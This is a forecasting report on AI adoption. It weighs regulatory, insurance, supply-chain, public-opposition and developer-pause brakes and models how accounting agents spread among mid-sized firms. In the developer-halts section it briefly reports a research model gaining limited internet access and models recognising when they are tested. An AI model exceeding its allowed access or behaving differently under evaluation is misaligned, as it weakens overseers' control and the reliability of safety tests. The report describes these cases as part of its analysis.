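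Governments can also loosen the rules directly. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and credit. Most of these duties were to start in August 2026 and the rest a year later. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed weren't ready, and businesses had lobbied for more time. The amendment also tightened the law in one respect by banning apps that create fake nude images of real people.

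American proposals go much further in the other direction. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) reports that Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, for the next Congress. Neither has become law. The narrower ban would restrict the research loop but not existing products, so it would slow the growth of capability, C, without immediately reducing p or q.

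Insurers can slow adoption without any new law. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Insurers can absorb one customer's large loss, but a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of losses at once. A firm that can't insure an AI agent may keep a person in charge of the agent's decisions.

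This brake should weaken where insurers have a record of claims. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25 million driverless miles and found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than with human drivers. Insurers can set prices from figures like those, but they have nothing comparable for an agent that negotiates contracts and may change every few months.

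The AI Futures Project expects AI to weaken the rules as well as speed up the paperwork, because officials increasingly rely on it. It cites the American tariffs announced in April 2025, which resembled a formula that four popular AI models gave when asked how to calculate tariffs. The government denied using AI. Even if an official did take a chatbot's advice, that advice was about tariffs, not rules on AI. Political spending is a more ordinary way for money from AI to weaken those rules. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. People decide how to spend that money, as they did in earlier industries. There is no good evidence that an AI system's own outputs have loosened a law that restricts AI.

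### Chips, memory and electricity

Telephone companies in many countries once had far more people wanting a phone than lines to give them. *Innovation Diffusion in the Presence of Supply Restrictions* (Jain, Mahajan and Muller, 1991) extended the Bass model to telephones in Israel by separating people who had a phone from those who had applied and were waiting. When there is a waiting list, the number of new adopters each year depends on how fast the company can lay cable, so a forecaster can learn little from it about demand.

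When computing capacity is short, AI companies rarely need a waiting list, because they can limit messages, slow down responses or switch free users to a smaller model. A shortage therefore reduces how heavily each person uses AI before it reduces the number of users.

Memory chips are the clearest shortage in 2026. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, December 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29 percent this year, and shipments of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. This could slow AI's own spread, because most people in poorer countries reach chatbots through a cheap phone. Chip makers can add factories, but each one takes years to build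 and equip.

Government policy causes part of the chip shortage. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule makes computing power scarcer for Chinese developers and may leave more for others.

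Arranging a data centre's electricity supply takes longer than constructing the building. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) puts typical construction time at 12 to 18 months. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that buyers of large power transformers, which connect such sites to the grid, waited 128 weeks on average. Buyers have found other suppliers, and American imports of these transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to Slashdot's *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Have Been Delayed or Canceled*.

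Axios reported in February that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could face delays, since up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction. That is probably too pessimistic. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, 2026) rejects a similar claim about the United States and argues for checking each project's filings. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) expects companies to add just over 100 gigawatts worldwide in five years, about half of what they have announced. A forecaster should discount announcements heavily, but 100 gigawatts would still be a very large expansion.

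Better software eases the limit on chip supply by letting the same chips serve more people. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and software improvements make running a model roughly 3.2 times as efficient each year, so together they raise capacity more than tenfold. But if office workers each used 20 times as much computation after moving from a chatbot to agents, total capacity after a year of growth would support only about half as many agent users as there had been chatbot users. Companies also use part of every gain to run larger models, which need more memory.

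Efficient software helps even less when each customer needs a machine. Waymo can improve the software across its whole fleet at almost no cost, but it needs roughly twice as many cars to carry twice as many passengers at rush hour. AI may eventually help design better chips, plan power lines and run factories, but in 2026 it can shorten the engineering and permit work for an electrical transformer much more than the manufacturing.

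### Opposition from the public

Public resistance can keep a technology out of most of one region for decades while it spreads in another. American farmers plant genetically modified seed on more than 90 percent of their corn land. European voters and shoppers were much more hostile to the technology, so farmers in the European Union can grow only one modified variety, and few outside Spain and Portugal do.

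Public opinion of AI is poor and has been getting worse. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. An AP-NORC poll from October 2026 is titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Yet the share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 18 to 44 percent between 2023 and 2026, so many people evidently use a technology that worries them. Giving up a useful product is a personal sacrifice that does nothing to slow the industry, whereas opposing a data centre takes a resident one evening at a council meeting and might stop the project.

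Local opposition has grown quickly. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports more than 300 temporary or permanent bans since 2023, the vast majority from 2026. By October, close to 500 communities had paused data centers, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). State governments have been more cautious. *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) found that state bills were struggling to pass while towns succeeded, and *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that governors and legislators were reluctant to follow New York.

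Local moratoriums have had little effect on data centre construction. SemiAnalysis examined projects one by one and found about 21 gigawatts planned in areas with a moratorium, but it expected delays to only three projects. Those three total about 2.3 gigawatts, or 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most moratoriums don't apply to a project's site, permit or timeline. The audit leaves out a pause by a Texas regulator, and it can't count projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. Bans passed in 2026 may affect data centres due in 2029 more than those already under construction.

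AI could help companies answer local objections, and a conversation with a chatbot can change people's opinions for a while. AI could also help residents write objections and find errors in a planning application. A growing number of users might become a political obstacle to strict limits, much as users attached to GPT-4o persuaded OpenAI to restore it. So far, neither AI-assisted persuasion nor the growing number of users has visibly reduced opposition.

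### When developers stop themselves

Developers have sometimes held back their own systems. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes the changes that followed, including one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

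OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) attributes the decision to poor results in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. These halts hurt a company whose revenue growth was slowing, but they were short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited weeks longer for a better model and kept using the old one in the meantime.

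Anthropic similarly restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, but in June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. One company's halt has a limited effect on adoption because customers can switch to a rival. A long pause would need several leading developers to agree or a government to require it, and in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

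AI could shorten these delays by doing more of the safety testing. OpenAI already has its strongest models continually test the systems that contain them. But more capable models also require more testing, and the results are harder to trust when a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

### Which brakes still hold

The ratings below compare how much pressure each brake exerted in late 2026 and about two years earlier. This pressure can grow without yet having much effect on adoption.

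| Brake | Rating | Evidence | Could a government or firm remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evidence, when a professional checks the answer | Weakened | Doctors and lawyers use chatbots without institutional trials | Already largely gone, though employers could restore it |
| Safety evidence, when AI acts alone | Unchanged | Strong injury data for Waymo on city streets, but freeway suspension and too few miles to judge deaths | They could stop requiring proof but not make it arrive sooner |
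| Law | Weakened | EU duties postponed; California opened to driverless trucks; US bans only proposed | Yes |
| Liability and insurance | Strengthened | Insurers seek to exclude AI claims | Partly, if a government covers or limits losses |
| Physical supply | Strengthened | AI takes about half of memory capacity; long waits for transformers | Only export controls and permit rules |
| Public opposition | Strengthened | Nearly 500 local pauses or bans, but few delayed projects | Governments could overrule local bans but not change opinion |
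| Developers' halts | Strengthened | OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved model, with delays of weeks | Yes |

Laws and halts by developers are the least dependable brakes in a long forecast, because a vote or a board meeting can end them. Physical supply is the most dependable for the next two or three years, since a memory-chip factory can't be built quickly, however much is spent. The need for evidence is between the two in dependability, because nobody can reduce the mileage needed for proof, but a government in a hurry could accept less proof.

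Brakes that depend on people's decisions can also become stricter suddenly. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

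## Combining the results in a forecast

A forecaster can combine loops and brakes by adding up how long each step of adoption takes, because AI may speed up some steps greatly and others not at all. Suppose adoption in a regulated industry takes ten years: three for firms to learn what the technology can do, three to integrate it with their systems and four to get approval. If AI makes the first two steps ten times faster, adoption still takes 4.6 years.

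| Step | Years before | Years after |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 3 | 0.3 |
| Integration | 3 | 0.3 |
| Approval | 4 | 4 |
| Total with approval | 10 | 4.6 |
| Total without approval | 6 | 0.6 |

The regulated industry adopts about 2.2 times as fast, and an industry that needs no approval adopts ten times as fast. In the regulated industry, approval now takes up 87 percent of the remaining time. Making learning and integration a hundred times faster instead of ten would save only another half year, while halving the approval time would save two years.

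The sum assumes that each step starts when the previous one ends. If firms can seek approval while they integrate the system, the original total is 3 + 4 = 7 years, and AI cuts it to 4.3 years. A single approval that covers every firm delays the start of the adoption curve. If each firm needs its own approval, the size of the regulator's staff limits how many can adopt each year, which flattens the curve.

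### Where each effect belongs

One improvement can affect a forecast in several ways. A better model attracts customers, for example, and their spending helps pay for the next model. A forecaster who raises q for the better model, raises it again for the revenue and then adds faster research has counted much of the same progress three times. The forecaster can avoid this by entering each effect in only one place.

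| Effect | Where to enter it | What to leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Capability, C | p, q and M, except through C |
| Chatbots recommending AI to managers | p | q |
| Agents doing installation work | An earlier date for routine use, and M if lower costs bring in smaller firms | q |
| Customers' spending on better models | b, the progress each user causes | a, the progress that needs no users |
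| Brakes | Only the difference from earlier products | Their average effect, which typical values of p and q already include |

### Agents in a mid-sized firm's accounts

As an example, consider a forecast for agents that handle routine accounting, such as matching invoices to payments. Let N be the share of American firms with 100 to 249 employees in which agents do at least half of this work. The forecast needs a starting value for N, but survey estimates differ greatly.

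Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that 4.7 percent of enterprises used AI for accounting or financial management in 2025. In September 2025, nearly 7 percent of finance chiefs at American enterprises had agents in live finance workflows, according to PYMNTS's *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications*. Deloitte's *Trust main barrier to agentic AI adoption in finance and accounting* reports that 13.5 percent of organisations use such agents. Accounting Seed's *The State of AI in Accounting* (2026) found that 16 percent of finance teams used AI in day-to-day accounting.

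Research commissioned by Maximor, a technology vendor, produced much higher figures. Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic AI is handling more finance work* reports that 28 percent of 100 finance chiefs at mid-sized companies said agents handled at least half of their accounting and finance work. CFO Dive reports that 88 percent used at least one agentic tool.

The 28 percent is hard to believe as a national estimate. In October 2026, only 33.5 percent of firms with 100 to 249 employees used AI for anything, according to Willison's chart of Census data. To reach 28 percent, five in six of the firms using AI would need agents doing half of their accounts. Yet Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that 57 percent of firms with AI used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing.

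RSM's *Middle Market AI Survey 2026* (2026) is a better guide, though it covers only firms that already use AI and defines mid-sized by revenue. Of those firms, 36 percent had fully embedded AI across their core processes. Applying that to the 33.5 percent gives 12 percent of all firms. Some of those will not have handed most of their accounting to agents, so we start at 8 percent.

We set p and q to 0.03 and 0.38, the values typical of earlier products. These values fit American firms' overall use of AI surprisingly well. If we start from the 17.3 percent that Kent Applied charts for mid-November 2025 and set the ceiling at 100 percent, the model predicts 24.9 percent by early October 2026, and the survey found 24.6 percent. One year of agreement is only mild support for these values, since a logistic curve with p at zero and q at 0.5 fits just as well.

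Fitting p and q to the accounting surveys would probably be worse. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass curve to early adoption of home solar panels and used it to predict later quarters. Because adoption had not yet formed an S-shape, the predictions were off by 47 percent on average, compared with 16 percent for a model of individual decisions.

### Three forecasts

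All three forecasts use the extended Bass equation in yearly steps. C starts at 1 in 2027, and every value below is illustrative.

| Assumption | Fixed forecast | Rising forecast | Loop forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using agents this way at the end of 2026 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| p | 0.03 | 0.03 × C | 0.03 × C |
| q | 0.38 | 0.38 × C | 0.38 × C |
| M | 60% of firms | 60%, plus 4 points for each 0.1 rise in C, up to 90% | Same as rising forecast |
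| a, yearly rise in C without users | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b, extra yearly rise in C for each percentage point of firms | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Most firms that can switch in one year | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The 60 percent ceiling allows for firms whose records are too disorganised to automate. In RSM's survey, 34 percent of respondents named data quality as one of the greatest obstacles to using AI. The 12 percent limit reflects the supply of outside accountants, who we assume must test a firm's financial controls before it can rely on agents.

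In the fixed forecast for 2027, each remaining firm's chance of adopting is 0.03 + 0.38 × 8/60, or about 8.1 percent. With 52 percent of firms still to adopt, that adds 4.2 percentage points. Repeating the calculation gives the following shares, shown alongside those from a version of the loop with no yearly limit.

| End of year | Fixed | Rising | Loop | Loop without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
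| 2028 | 17% | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 2030 | 30% | 36% | 43% | 51% |
| 2032 | 43% | 60% | 67% | 90% |

Without the limit, the loop adds 4 points in 2027 and then 7, 12 and 20 points in the next three years, because each year's adopters improve the agents that later firms buy. The limit stops adoption from growing by more than 12 points a year from 2029 onwards, however good the agents become.

To see which assumption matters most, we halved and doubled each one in the loop forecast and recalculated the 2032 share, which was originally 67 percent.

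| Assumption | Share in 2032 if halved | Share in 2032 if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit of 12% | 42% | 90% |
| Starting share of 8% | 56% | 81% |
| q | 57% | 75% |
| Starting ceiling of 60% | 60% | 70% (raised to 90%, the maximum) |
| p | 63% | 71% |
| b | 65% | 68% |
| a | 66% | 68% |

The number of firms that accountants can approve each year affects the forecast most, while the strength of the loop has little effect. Once approvals reach that limit, a stronger loop only adds to the number of firms waiting. A forecaster with a week to work on this forecast would therefore do better to interview accounting firms about their capacity, and then get a better starting value, than to debate how fast AI will improve.

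The ceiling, M, matters more if p, q and M are fixed. With M at 90 percent instead of 60, the fixed forecast reaches 37 percent in 2030 and 57 percent in 2032, almost the same as the rising forecast. Even six years of adoption figures alone would not be enough to distinguish between these two forecasts.

### Common errors

A jump in sign-ups can look like a structural break, a lasting change in how a series behaves, and then reverse. Accounting Today's *Agentic AI deployments more than doubled over 2025* reports that in polls by the accounting firm KPMG, 11 percent of organisations had deployed agents in the first quarter of 2025 and 42 percent in the third. A logistic curve through those two points predicts 64 percent for the fourth quarter, but KPMG found about 26 percent and suggested that people's idea of what counts as an agent had changed. Even real sign-ups may have little effect at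 first. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

Slow adoption by firms doesn't prove that no loop exists. The fixed and loop forecasts are only two points apart at the end of 2028, and ordinary survey noise could hide that difference. In the Census series, measured use among all firms fell from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between two surveys in early 2026, then recovered. It also matters why firms are slow. In Maximor's survey, 86 percent of finance chiefs said their teams had come across inaccurate or invented data while using AI. If errors are holding firms back, more reliable agents could lead many of them to adopt AI quickly, but better agents won't help much if firms are waiting for an accountant.

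Some forecasters extrapolate a loop past its limit. A forecaster who watched the loop accelerate until 2029 and ignored the supply of accountants would predict 90 percent adoption by 2032 instead of 67 percent. Growth may also overshoot. In Roman and Bertolotti's model of supply, demand and investment, too much investment produces booms and busts, so a loop may not end in a smooth plateau.

Using one curve for all industries causes large errors even when the national forecast is good. In May 2026, 39.7 percent of information businesses and 33.9 percent of finance and insurance businesses used AI, compared with about 14 percent of retailers and 19.8 percent of all firms, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). With the typical p and q and a ceiling of 100 percent, information businesses would reach 50 percent adoption in 0.9 years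 and retailers in 3.7 years, while the national curve gives 3 years. Industries may also have different ceilings. Use in the information and finance sectors had not changed significantly since December, although both were far from 100 percent.

### When to change forecasts

The thresholds below are our judgements, and the last column gives the data needed to check them.

| Observation | Threshold | Change | Data source |
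|---|---|---|---|
| Firms adopt AI faster than they planned | Use exceeds the forecast firms made six months earlier by more than 4 points, in two successive half-years | Fixed to rising | Census business survey |
| Accounting agents spread unusually fast | Adoption rises by more than 10 points in a year | Fixed to rising, or to loop if it happens before 2030 | Annual survey of mid-sized firms |
| New abilities reach routine use sooner | Time from release to weekly use by 10 percent of firms falls by half between two products of similar price and difficulty | Fixed to rising | AI companies' usage records |
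| Earlier customers make later installations easier | With the same model, installation time falls by 20 percent each time the number of customers doubles | Rising to loop | Software sellers' installation records |
| The approval limit applies | Firms typically wait more than six months for an accountant to test their controls | Stop raising the forecast when demand rises | Survey of accounting firms |
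| Adoption stalls | Less than 3 points of growth in each of two successive years | Lower M | Annual survey of mid-sized firms |

The first threshold can be used now, because the Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months' time. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared these answers with later use and found that adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then faster, and recently close to expectations. For example, TechInformed reports that in late 2025 over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the average error was within 2 points, so a gap of 4 points would be at least twice the average. The error varied greatly between industries.

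The latest gap is above average but doesn't cross the threshold. Bonney and colleagues report that firms' answers in April 2026 implied about 22 percent would be using AI by the autumn. In early October, 24.6 percent were using it, 2.6 points more. Another gap of that size in spring 2027 would be a reason to examine the rising forecast more closely.

Changes in the survey could produce a false alarm. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" in its question because of an executive order. Measured use went from 24.6 percent to 24.2 and then 25.0, so the new name seems to have made little difference. The broader question introduced in November 2025 made a much bigger difference for accounting. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes interviews showing that some firms using AI for accounting had answered no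 to the old question because they weren't using it to produce goods or services.

Nobody yet publishes the annual survey needed to check two of the thresholds. The Bureau's AI supplement covers 15 business functions, including finance, but a firm that uses a chatbot to draft one payment reminder could count as a user. A pollster would need to ask mid-sized firms how much of their routine accounting is done by agents, and define an agent the same way every year.

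We would currently give the fixed forecast a probability of 50 percent, the rising forecast 40 percent and the loop forecast 10 percent. The typical values have fitted firms' recent adoption well, and there is little evidence so far that each new customer improves the product for later ones, as the loop requires. Suppose accounting agents gain more than 10 points in some year before 2032. If we thought this had a 5 percent chance of happening under the fixed forecast, 60 percent under the rising one and 90 percent under the loop, the probabilities would become 7, 68 and 25 percent. The rising forecast would still be more than twice as likely as the loop.
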